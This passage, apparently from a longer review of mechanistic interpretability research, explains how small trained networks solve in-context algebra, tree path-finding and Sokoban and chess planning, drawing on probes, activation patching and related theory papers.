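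When an exact repeat is present, the head attends to its answer and raises that letter's logit, even if the reversed fact is also present. When only the reversed fact is present, it attends to that fact's answer instead. The head copies answers whether or not they are true. When Todd and colleagues inserted the false fact "kc = j" into a sequence that already contained "kc = f", the head attended to both answers and promoted both.

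The same weakness appears in dihedral groups. On commutative-copying sequences from those groups, the letter it promoted most was the one with the most attention in 97% of cases, but was correct in only 32.5%. The rest of the network then has to correct the prediction.

### Recognising the identity

To answer "tk =" after "mk = m", the network has to recognize k as the identity and output the other letter. It does this with two operations, which Todd and colleagues call query promotion and identity demotion. In query promotion, head 3.1 raises the logits of both letters in the query, t and k. In identity demotion, head 3.6, the copying head, attends to earlier facts that show which letter is the identity and lowers the logit of k, leaving t as the answer.

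Todd and colleagues tested the two operations separately. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, they found that queries with and without an identity element differ along a single direction in the output of the last attention layer. When they shifted the activations for ordinary queries along this direction, the network answered with one of the query's own letters in 99.2% of 5,000 cases. It gave the two letters nearly equal logits, as expected from promotion without demotion.

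Next they replaced one earlier fact with a false one implying that one of the query's letters was the identity. The network then answered with the other letter in 96.1% of cases when the false fact implied that the left letter was the identity, and in 79.6% when it implied that the right letter was. The false fact could be used to control demotion, just as the direction could be used to control promotion.

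These experiments are good evidence that the two operations are separate. The evidence that head 3.6 performs the demotion is less direct, because it comes from reading the head's output with the logit lens, and a false fact could also affect other heads.

### Ruling out every other answer

Cancellation is closer to what people would call deduction. Suppose the network has seen "mk = m" and "mt = k" and must complete "mm =". The answer can't be m, because mm would then equal mk, and combining both sides with the inverse of m would give m = k, but m and k are different elements. The answer can't be k for the same reason, since mm would then equal mt. The group has only three elements, so mm = t. This matches addition modulo 3 with k = 0, m = 1 and t = 2, where mm is 1 + 1 = 2.

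In general, for a query xy, the algorithm takes the difference between two sets:

answer = S_closure − S_cancel

S_closure contains every letter that has appeared in a fact with x or y, here {m, k, t}. The name comes from closure, the rule that combining two elements of a group always gives another element of that group. S_cancel contains the answers to earlier facts with x on the left or y on the right, here {m, k}. The query is solved if exactly one letter remains after removing the letters in S_cancel from S_closure.

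If the network computes these sets separately, combining the closure set from one sequence with the cancellation set from another should produce the letter left over from this mixture, even if that letter is wrong for both original sequences. Todd and colleagues trained a projection to find a part of the last attention layer's output that would have this effect when patched. For the closure set, 16 dimensions were enough to produce the predicted answer 99.9% of the time. A different group of 16 dimensions worked almost as reliably for the cancellation set, once the researchers excluded queries involving the identity.

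Training a projection is a free search, so it can find a route the network doesn't normally use. This is less of a worry here because two attention heads together do much of what S_cancel requires. Head 3.2 puts 74.4% of its attention on the answers to facts that share the query's left letter, and it lowers the logits of those answers. Head 3.4 does the same for the right letter, with 57.1% of its attention.

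The network's behaviour on quasigroups is even better evidence. In a quasigroup's multiplication table, every element appears exactly once in each row and column, as digits do in a sudoku, so elimination works even though the operation needn't be associative. Overall accuracy on non-copyable quasigroup queries never exceeded 50%, but on those where elimination leaves one candidate, accuracy reached about 100% with 50 facts.

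The network did surprisingly well on non-copyable semigroup queries. Cancellation can't be the whole reason, because semigroups are associative but needn't obey the cancellation law. The network may have learned more about associativity than the targeted test suggests, or the semigroups may have been easy, since many small ones have very repetitive multiplication tables.

### Did the changing meanings matter?

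Todd and colleagues attribute these symbolic methods to the structure of the task, in which letters have no fixed meaning. Comparing their network with Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network can't establish this, because too much else differs. The modular-addition network has one layer and receives a single sum, while the algebra network has four layers and can receive up to 200 facts.

More controlled evidence comes from Li and Webb's pattern task, where the abstract symbol lost nearly all its effect as more tokens acquired fixed roles. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found a similar division within single networks. They asked the networks which of two items ranked higher, for example after stating that A is above B and B is above C. For a ranking learned in training, small transformers were more accurate when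 the items were further apart, as they would be if each item had a position on a line. For new items ranked only in the prompt, accuracy fell with distance, because distant pairs need more reasoning steps. Of 18 pretrained language models, 15 showed both effects.

So a network doesn't have to use only one style. In a pretrained model, "7" has a stable meaning while the meaning of "x" changes, and the model may well handle the two symbols by different mechanisms.

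### What the coverage figures measure

Coverage is the share of problems that an algorithm could solve, whether or not the network uses it. Todd and colleagues wrote programs for all five algorithms and ran them on 2,000 random training sequences and 2,000 sequences in which copying was impossible. They applied the programs one after another, each only to the problems still unsolved:

| Applied in this order | Training sequences | Copying impossible |
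|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | – |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | – |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Closure-based cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associative composition | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All five algorithms | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| The network's accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The percentages are areas under curves, in effect averages over sequences of different lengths. The totals come within two or three points of the network's accuracy, but that is not enough to conclude that the five algorithms explain nearly everything the network does.

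First, the individual shares depend on the order of the programs. In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, copying solves 70 and identity recognition solves 30, including 25 that both solve. If copying goes first, it gets credit for 70 and identity recognition for 5. In the opposite order, identity recognition gets credit for 30 and copying for 45. The total is 75 either way. The 4.2% share for identity recognition is therefore weak evidence of how often the network recognises an identity.

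The totals don't have this problem, but the network and the programs could have similar totals while solving different problems. The programs leave 15.3% of the non-copyable problems unsolved. The network must solve some of these, equal to at least 2.6% of all non-copyable problems and could solve up to the full 15.3% if it fails on enough of the problems that the programs solve. Its score also includes lucky guesses. The gap between the network's score and the programs' is largest for sequences with few facts, where elimination might leave only two or three candidates.

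The share for commutative copying may also be too high. The paper's pseudocode counts a query as solvable whenever the reversed fact is present, without checking that the reversed fact gives the correct answer, which it often doesn't in a dihedral group.

Associative composition is the weakest part of the account. It is credited with 16.9% of the non-copyable problems, but the network scored only about 60% on sequences designed for it. If the network solved 60% of that share and everything credited to identity recognition and cancellation, the explained total would be about 78%, and the gap to the network's accuracy would grow from 2.6 points to about 9. This estimate is rough because the 60% comes from specially built sequences of one length.

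A correct answer on an associative problem doesn't show that the network composed the facts. The example in the earlier table gives tt = m, mt = k and kt = t, and asks for mm. The last fact shows that k is the identity, so mk = m, which means mm can't be m. The second fact means mm can't be k either. That leaves t, with no use of associativity. None of the five programs would find this route, because it uses identity recognition to supply a fact for cancellation, and a list of separate skills can easily miss such combinations.

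Results from networks of other sizes also suggest that associativity isn't essential. An eight-layer version scored 51.6% on the associative test and a four-layer version scored 85.9%, but both scored 99.4% on the general test with non-copyable queries. Perhaps elimination is enough to answer almost every query once a sequence contains enough facts. Associative composition could still matter in short sequences, and Todd and colleagues didn't trace a mechanism for it.

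### The order in which the skills appear

Todd and colleagues tracked each skill during training. The skills appeared in the same order in several runs, and the stages correspond to drops and plateaus in the training loss.

1. The network learns where the equals signs and commas go.
2. It learns closure and, at about the same time, query promotion.
3. It learns to copy exact repeats, then reversed facts.
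4. It improves on cancellation and identity recognition together.
5. It begins to solve some associative problems.

The network probably learns closure early because closure is useful even when the network isn't giving an answer. After reading the first letter of a new fact, the network has to predict the second, which could be any member of the same group. It spreads its predictions almost evenly over the group's letters. Todd and colleagues found that the network uses the same components to compute closure here and at the equals sign.

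Query promotion alone gives about 50% accuracy on identity problems, because it leaves two candidates, one of which is correct. Accuracy rises further only when the network learns to demote the identity.

Dahiya and Blondin found in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) that promotion also comes before demotion in Pythia, a family of pretrained language models. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", but early in training the models prefer "John". At its worst, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, while the head that later suppresses it barely attended to it. In three models, transplanting the mature suppressing head into the early model produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

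Todd and colleagues suggest that cancellation and identity recognition improve together because both require demoting wrong answers, and the model had already learned the promoting part of each skill. The timing fits, but the interventions don't show that the two skills use the same components. Heads 3.2 and 3.4 demote answers for cancellation, whereas head 3.6 demotes the identity, so the skills seem to share a type of operation but carry it out in different places. When Todd and colleagues included identity queries in training the projection for the cancellation set, its success rate stalled at about 75%. Queries without an identity make up 71.1% of the non-copyable problems, so the projection was apparently working on those and failing on most of the others.

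*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked how nine language models learned 91 simple and composite tasks during training. The models learned copying first and usually learned composite tasks after their components. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This could mean that models build composite skills from simple ones, or just that simple tasks are easier, so a fixed order doesn't show that later skills depend on earlier ones.

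A stronger test is to prevent a network from learning one skill and see which others fail. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) did this with small transformers that add four numbers. People start with the units and carry leftwards, but the transformers learned the thousands digit first and the units last. Replacing the thousands digit of the answers with a random one stopped the networks from learning the lower digits. Keeping the answers correct but not training the networks on that digit had the same effect. So the later skills do depend on the earlier one, though in the opposite order from what a person would expect.

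The algebra task has no comparable experiment, but one result suggests that the later skills don't depend on practice at copying. When Todd and colleagues put more groups into each sequence, fewer facts repeated, so the network had fewer chances to copy, yet it mastered non-copyable queries sooner. A network can also learn to copy without mastering the other skills. A version with a residual stream of only 256 numbers copied perfectly but scored 61.3% on non-copyable queries.

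### One head, several skills

Head 3.6 copies answers on copyable sequences, but on identity problems it helps by lowering the logit of the identity. A researcher who studied only copying would patch the head, find an effect of 0.91 and call it a copying head. They would then wrongly predict that it raises the logit of whatever answer it attends to, even on identity problems. Someone who studied only identity recognition would make the opposite mistake and call it a suppressing head.

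Ablation wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because removing the head should damage both skills. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes this point about attention heads in general and cites a head in another four-layer transformer that serves several functions depending on context.

Separate studies would also miss that the head's response to an exact repeat takes priority over its response to a reversed fact, because a researcher can see this only in a sequence that contains both. How the head switches from raising a logit to lowering one is still unexplained. It transforms information with the same matrix in every case, and attention weights are never negative, so the difference must come from which positions the head attends to and what earlier layers have stored there. Examining the head alone therefore can't explain the switch.

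Todd and colleagues found both roles because they trained one network on the whole task and then tested it on one skill at a time. This design keeps much of the experimental control of an isolated study while letting the mechanisms develop together. Five networks, each trained on a single skill, might have solved all five test sets without any of them having a head that both copies answers and suppresses the identity.

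## One operation repeated: finding a path through a tree

Finding a path through a tree requires the network to repeat little more than one skill, stepping from a node to its neighbour, whereas the algebra task needs several. In early 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues analysed the internals of a small transformer trained to find such paths. Their study was one of the first attempts to explain how a network performs a whole multi-step symbolic task, and theorists have since adopted the same task.

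Each tree has 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges in random order, then gives a goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and the root. The network must output the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. Here is a smaller tree of the same kind:

```
        A
       / \
      B   C
     / \   \
    D   E   F
       / \
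      G   H
```

The prompt might be `E→G, A→C, B→D, A→B, E→H, C→F, B→E, goal G, start A`, and the correct output is `B E G`. The hard part is the first node, because the edges A→B and A→C don't show which child leads to G. The network would have to try different branches if it searched down from A, but it would have no choices to make if it searched up from G, since every node has only one parent.

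The network has six layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 128 numbers, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Memorisation can't explain this, because the training set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible trees.

### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network works backwards. In the small tree, it would find the first node like this.

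1. In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end. The position of G in "E→G" then holds both E and G.
2. The same head copies the goal, G, to the final position, where the current node is A.
3. In layer 2, the head at the final position looks for the edge that ends in G and fetches its start, E. The head in layer 3 does the same with E and fetches B, and the head in layer 4 does it with B and fetches A.

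The final position now holds the whole path from G up to A, and the network outputs B, the node just below A. It then traces the path up from G again to find the next node.

The heads that climb the tree are called deduction heads. They are induction heads in reverse, copying what came before an earlier occurrence of a token instead of what came after it. Layer 1 only prepares the edges and the goal, which leaves five layers to climb one level each.

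Probes provide evidence for the preparatory steps. The F1 score for reading the goal at positions along the path rises from 0.03 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it, and so does the score for reading a whole edge at its end node. At an edge's start node, the score reaches only 0.19, as expected, because that position can't attend to the end node that follows it.

The evidence for the climb comes from causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 writes the node two levels above the goal and nothing else that matters, then replacing its output in the small tree with its output from any other tree where B is two levels above the goal should not affect the network's performance. For paths of up to five edges, such replacements preserved close to 100% of performance.

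### Stretches prepared in advance

Climbing isn't enough for a path like `A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H`, where H is the goal. Climbing five levels from H only reaches C, but the network has to reach B to choose the correct child of A.

The network gets further by climbing the tree from several nodes at once. Some positions in the prompt are not otherwise needed, such as the commas, or start nodes that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. The network uses these positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, as working memory. Layer 1 copies a node of the tree into each register token, and the following layers climb from that node just as they climb from the goal.

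Suppose one register token starts at E. By the end of layer 4 it has climbed to B, while the final position has climbed from H to E. Both paths include E, so the final position can copy the register token's path and get from E to B in a single layer, which is called path merging.

The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the network has to prepare these stretches without information about the goal. The stretches' starting nodes are mostly fixed. For example, the token at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the edge list. The network's algorithm is therefore only partly symbolic. The deduction heads treat all nodes alike, but swapping the labels of two nodes could change which stretches the network prepares.

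Brinkmann and colleagues inferred from the attention patterns which stretch each register token should hold after layer 4, and a linear probe recovered these stretches with an F1 score of 0.93. They then replaced the register activations with those from other trees. The swap had no effect on paths of up to four edges, almost none on paths of five, and a considerable effect on longer ones. The network therefore uses the stored stretches only when the plain climb cannot cover the whole path.

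### A heuristic for the remaining cases

Even on long paths, the answer depends on both the stored stretches and a one-step look-ahead. The heads in the last two layers run this look-ahead, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

These heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its end and raises the logit of its start. Each node already on the path also has its own logit lowered. Suppose the network is at P, whose children are Q, a leaf, and R, which leads on to S and then to T, another leaf. If every effect had a size of one, the scores would be:

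| Node | From the edge that ends there | From the edge that starts there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0 (P→Q is ignored) | none | 0 |
| R | 0 (P→R is ignored) | +1 | +1 |
| S | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| T | −1 | none | −1 |

The heuristic selects R without using the goal. This is a good guess if the goal is far away, because a path can't continue through a leaf. It works especially well in small trees, where a long path leaves few nodes for side branches, so the wrong child is often a leaf. If neither child is a leaf, the heuristic is of little use.

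Probe results fit this account. Probes trained to read the current node's children from the final position score zero after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The evidence for the details of the mechanism is the heads' weights and their contributions to the logits in an example, which is weaker than the interventions that support the climb and the merging.

The look-ahead and merging also help explain where causal scrubbing fails. On paths of more than five edges, the deduction-head account still describes most of what the heads in the first four layers do, but when the researchers made the same replacements in the last two layers, the network gave wrong answers with high confidence.

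### What a study of the climbing step would miss

A researcher isolating the deduction step would probably use short paths, where climbing alone determines the answer. They would find the deduction heads and could correctly predict that the network climbs at most five levels. But they would also expect the network to fail on longer paths and would describe the heads in layers 5 and 6 as ordinary deduction heads, which is true only for short paths. They would make the same kind of mistake with the copying head in Todd and colleagues' algebra network.

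The register tokens would be even easier to overlook. A probe would find parts of the tree in them, but patching the tokens on a short path changes nothing, so the researcher would reasonably conclude that the network doesn't use them.

The whole-task analysis also doesn't establish how many of the long paths the network finds by merging and how many by the look-ahead. More importantly, Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed it only on lists that run from the leaves up to the root. Their first observations of other orders suggest similar mechanisms with small differences, such as different register tokens.

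This limit probably matters more for merging than for the climb from the goal, because the final position can attend to every edge, whatever the order, while a register token can use only the edges listed before it. The researchers also gave each node two tokens, one for when it starts an edge and another for when it ends one. Language models reading ordinary text don't have these paired tokens, and the researchers say it is unclear whether such models use similar mechanisms.

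### How far one forward pass can go

Merging lets a network do much more without writing out its steps. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task that chains k induction steps, each starting from the result of the one before. They proved that about log₂ k layers are enough, because each layer can double the distance covered. Assuming a widely used conjecture about parallel computing, they also proved that transformers of limited size can't do the task with substantially fewer layers. Transformers they trained on the task followed the same pattern.

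The exact reach depends on the order of the facts, as Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks*, worked out. They assume that a position can collect information from any earlier position that shares a symbol with it. In the least favourable order, each layer joins two neighbouring stretches, so the length roughly doubles. In the most favourable, a stretch can grow at both ends at once, and the length roughly triples. With L layers, the longest chain a network can follow is between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps:

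| Layers | One step per layer | Merging, least favourable order | Merging, most favourable order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 5 | 31 | 121 |

A three-layer transformer trained by Tian and colleagues solved all three-step problems but only 46.1% of four-step ones. According to the theory, it should solve a four-step problem only if the third fact comes after both the second and the fourth. It scored about 90% on problems that met this condition and about 20% on the others. An average over all orders would hide this difference, which is another reason to analyze the path-finding network on other edge lists.

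No path in a 16-node tree has more than 15 edges, so six layers should be enough to solve every tree by merging alone. Brinkmann and colleagues' network instead climbs one level at a time in most of its layers and relies partly on a heuristic. Its residual stream may be too small for merging alone, since the theory assumes as much room as necessary. Training may also have failed to find the better algorithm.

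### Whether training finds the algorithm

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path between them. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually a step or two away, and a network trained on such graphs did badly when it had to look further ahead. Another network was trained on graphs that required each look-ahead distance equally often and ruled out simple heuristics. It was almost perfect on all the test sets.

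To learn how the successful networks worked, Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights one by one and traced which input features each important weight depended on. In nearly all examples they found path merging, this time at every node. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer combines overlapping sets, so the sets can double in size. They did not find this algorithm when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

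Path merging therefore occurs in more than one network and with more than one edge order. It also casts doubt on whether the deduction step is the natural unit of analysis. Climbing one level is the same as merging a stretch of path with a single edge, so "merge two overlapping stretches" may describe the skill better. A study that tested only one level at a time couldn't distinguish between these two descriptions.

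As the graphs grew, training succeeded less often. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks for each maximum graph size, and almost none learned the task for the largest graphs. Bigger networks didn't learn it more reliably. The researchers suggest that much larger models, other architectures or a curriculum that starts with easy problems might help.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed any such curriculum. Their graphs have several branches of equal length that meet at the start, and the network has to name the first node on the branch that ends in the goal. Each network trained on a single branch length:

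| Model | Greatest branch length at which it beat chance |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given worked examples but no training | 7 |

Eight layers would leave room to climb seven levels, so the number of layers doesn't explain the small transformer's limit of three. Some of the language models trained on problems of length five also beat chance at length eight, but none could learn the task when trained only at length six or more. Xu and colleagues conclude that finding the strategy is harder than carrying it out, since training only on long problems gives no credit for a partial solution. In the tree task, by contrast, the network has to predict every node on the path, and the last few are always close to the goal. Every long problem therefore includes several short ones, which probably helped the network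 learn to climb.

The language models' errors also suggest that they stop partway up the tree. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on branches longer than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch other than the first.

A network may also keep a heuristic because some of its training problems are too hard for its algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine whether two nodes are connected for distances of up to 3^L. Training graphs within that limit strengthen the correct algorithm, while graphs beyond it strengthen a shortcut based on how many edges each node has. Training only on graphs within the limit also led ordinary transformers to learn the algorithm.

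The look-ahead in the tree network may have a similar origin, because it reduces errors on exactly the paths hardest for climbing and merging. Training the same network only on trees with short paths would test this. If the explanation is right, the look-ahead should not appear.

### When the network writes out its steps

Most of this machinery becomes unnecessary if the network can write the path from the goal upwards before giving its answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that training then leads a one-layer transformer to a correct solution that also works on new trees. A single head is enough to write the path from the goal to the root. If x is the node it has just reached, it gives each edge the attention score

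score(edge) = α if the edge ends in x, otherwise 0

and then writes the start of the edge with the most attention. Training increases α. With 15 edges, the right one gets about 90% of the attention at α = 5 and over 99.9% at α = 10.

Finding a path through a tree repeats the deduction step from token to token instead of layer to layer. To give the path in the usual direction, the network first writes it backwards and then reverses it. This takes two heads: one finds the next node, and the other tracks the direction and switches it at the root. The proof simplifies the problem by presenting each edge as a single vector, so the network doesn't have to join the edge's two ends.

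General graphs are harder because the search can run into dead ends. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers are enough for depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as possible and backs up when it gets stuck. One head in the second layer raises the logits of unvisited children by about c₁, and another raises the logit of the node to return to by about c₂. Because c₁ is larger than c₂, the network moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise goes back, so it needs no separate controller to choose between the two operations.

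More layers let the network look ahead before each move. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check whether a child node leads to the goal within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or nine steps for six layers.

Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can produce the two-layer solution, but their proof fixes the first layer in advance and uses specially designed training examples. Saparov and colleagues trained every layer, but they also designed their training graphs so that short and long retreats from dead ends were equally common. A three-layer transformer could learn to continue a depth-first search on every graph size they tried, but learning became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed more computation to learn it. Xu and colleagues used simpler branching graphs, on which models that learned to write the path backwards from the goal solved problems of length 20 after only 20 training updates.

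## Planning in networks that play Sokoban and chess

A player of Sokoban or chess has to work out what each move would do, compare alternatives, avoid dead ends and commit to a first move before carrying out the rest. Playing either game is therefore a whole task that combines these skills. The games' symbolic structure is fully known because the rules are exact, and a program can list every legal move and often compute the best one. Researchers can therefore compare the information stored in a network with the right answer, square by square. Training rewarded good play without telling the networks to plan, so any planning they do is learned.

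Such planning resembles symbolic reasoning in some ways. The consequences of a move follow from the rules, and each imagined move starts from the position that the last one left. But a rook moves the same way in every game, whereas the letters in the algebra task changed meaning from one problem to the next. Training can therefore build the rules of a game into the weights, and the network can apply them without variable binding. The network is also judged on its moves and not on how it derived them. Most chess positions are too complicated to calculate to the end, so even a careful player relies partly on general judgements, such as that the king should be kept safe.

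### A Sokoban network that behaves like a planner

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such puzzles called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent convolutional network rather than a transformer. It keeps a stack of grids, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. Small sets of weights, called kernels, update each square from the 3×3 block around it. The version researchers have analysed has three layers and runs all of them three times before every move. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, so it receives rewards but has no separate simulator for trying out moves. Even so, it benefits from extra computation, and showing it the first board ten times before it moves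 improves its solve rate by 4.7%.

Because a complicated set of heuristics might also benefit from extra time, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count a network as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions.

To find the plans, the researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". A probe given only the 32 numbers stored at a square did far better than one given the board, and adding the numbers from neighbouring squares barely helped. The network therefore stores its forecast square by square. When drawn as arrows on the board, the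 forecasts usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar length, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. This is good evidence that the plans influence the moves.

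The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a decoded route runs into an obstacle and then changes. The claim that the network searches forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time also came from looking at decoded plans, and needed a description of the computation to support it.

### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, supplied much of that description for another network with the same architecture. They found that individual channels contain the plan, so reading it doesn't require a probe. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. They sorted all 96 channels of the network's hidden state into groups by hand. For some groups, they edited the values to make the network choose a different move,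 and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| Channel group | Channels | What the values mark | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will go, by direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the player will go, by direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Movement in several directions | – |
| Next action at the player's square | 4 | The next move | 98.9% |
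| Next action across the grid | 4 | The next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets | – |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | – |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning because those channels come just before the output, where an edit is almost certain to change the move. The box-movement score matters more, though it is only slightly above the 82.5% achieved by edits based on earlier probes. The gain over probes was much larger for the player's movement, from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to cases where the player is pushing a box, which they didn't exclude. The agent-movement channels don't affect the next move in those cases.

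Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term path channels cover later ones. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then a short-term channel stores it.

The first three groups in the table, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. To test whether they carry the plan from one move to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues erased their stored values at each step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels erased.

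### Building a plan and removing it

A kernel's weights show directly how a value at one square affects the squares around it, so Taufeeque and colleagues could read much of the algorithm from the weights.

1. Kernels that read the board put positive values next to boxes, targets and the player. These are the beginnings of paths.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen the paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
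3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a path from growing through them.
4. If several directions compete at the same square, their short-term channels suppress one another until the strongest is left.

Without the network's gates, which regulate how much each update counts, a channel for rightward pushes along one row behaves roughly like this:

R_new(x) = squash[a × R(x − 1) + b × R(x + 1) + s(x)]

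R(x) is the channel's value at square x, and "squash" keeps the result between −1 and 1. The weight a extends a path forward from a box, and b extends one backward from a target. The term s(x) is the board's contribution, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls.

The same weights also spread negative values. If a path from a box runs into a wall at square 6, the negative value there passes through b to square 5, then to square 4, and gradually erases the path. This gives the network a form of backtracking from the same kernels that build its plans, without a separate procedure.

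Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a large level where the path growing back from the target reaches a junction, goes straight on and ends at a wall. Normally, negative values spread back from the wall until the plan switches to the other branch. When they made the values at the wall positive, the plan went through the wall. They repeated the test on moves from 512 levels, choosing moments when part of a plan lost more than half its strength next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Competition between directions also produces negative values in the short-term channels, which may explain the lower figure.

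The algorithm also explains why the network usually takes the shortest route. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one tends to connect first and then suppress the others. To separate length from speed, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network chose the longer path when both were missing two squares, but chose the shorter path when the longer was missing three and the shorter two. Training had penalized the network 0.1 points per step, but the plan itself includes no such penalty. A researcher who tested only ordinary levels would probably have concluded that the network compares lengths.

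### What the Sokoban account leaves out

One sign of a good explanation is that it helps repair a failure. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, and on larger ones its path values fade before they reach the target. It can solve one zig-zag level only up to 15×15, but multiplying the kernels that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 raised the limit to 25×25. But with a factor of 1.4 on a 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

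Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four networks trained from other random starting points. Using an automatic labelling method, they found 28 to 36 channels for box and player movement in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The replication covered what the channels predict and the shape of the kernels but not the ablations, so those results still come from a single network.

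Erasing the 21 unlabelled channels along with 16 others had a fairly modest effect, so they are a less serious gap than two unexplained behaviours. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, which saves steps, but nobody knows what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues can explain how the network builds a path for one box much better than how it coordinates several, which it must do to solve a whole Sokoban puzzle.

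In one respect, the learned rules are as general as symbolic rules. A rule such as "a push to the right moves the box one square to the right" holds everywhere on the board. The network didn't have to learn this generality, because its architecture applies the same kernels at every square.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers have studied its policy network without the search, using the probabilities it gives every legal move in a single forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats the board's 64 squares as tokens, each of which can attend to all the others. It learned to reproduce move preferences produced by a search. Its training data therefore contained the results of planning, but the training did not require it to calculate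 variations internally.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a chess-playing network looks ahead. They used puzzles with one winning line. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4, the third move in the line counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

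They found three kinds of evidence.

- Patching in activations from a slightly altered position had an unusually large effect at the square where the third move lands. In layer 10, it lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any of the unrelated squares averaged 0.55.
- An attention head in layer 12, called L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that one attention weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads attend along the lines on which knights, bishops or rooks move, and seem to work out what a piece could do from its future square.
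- A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

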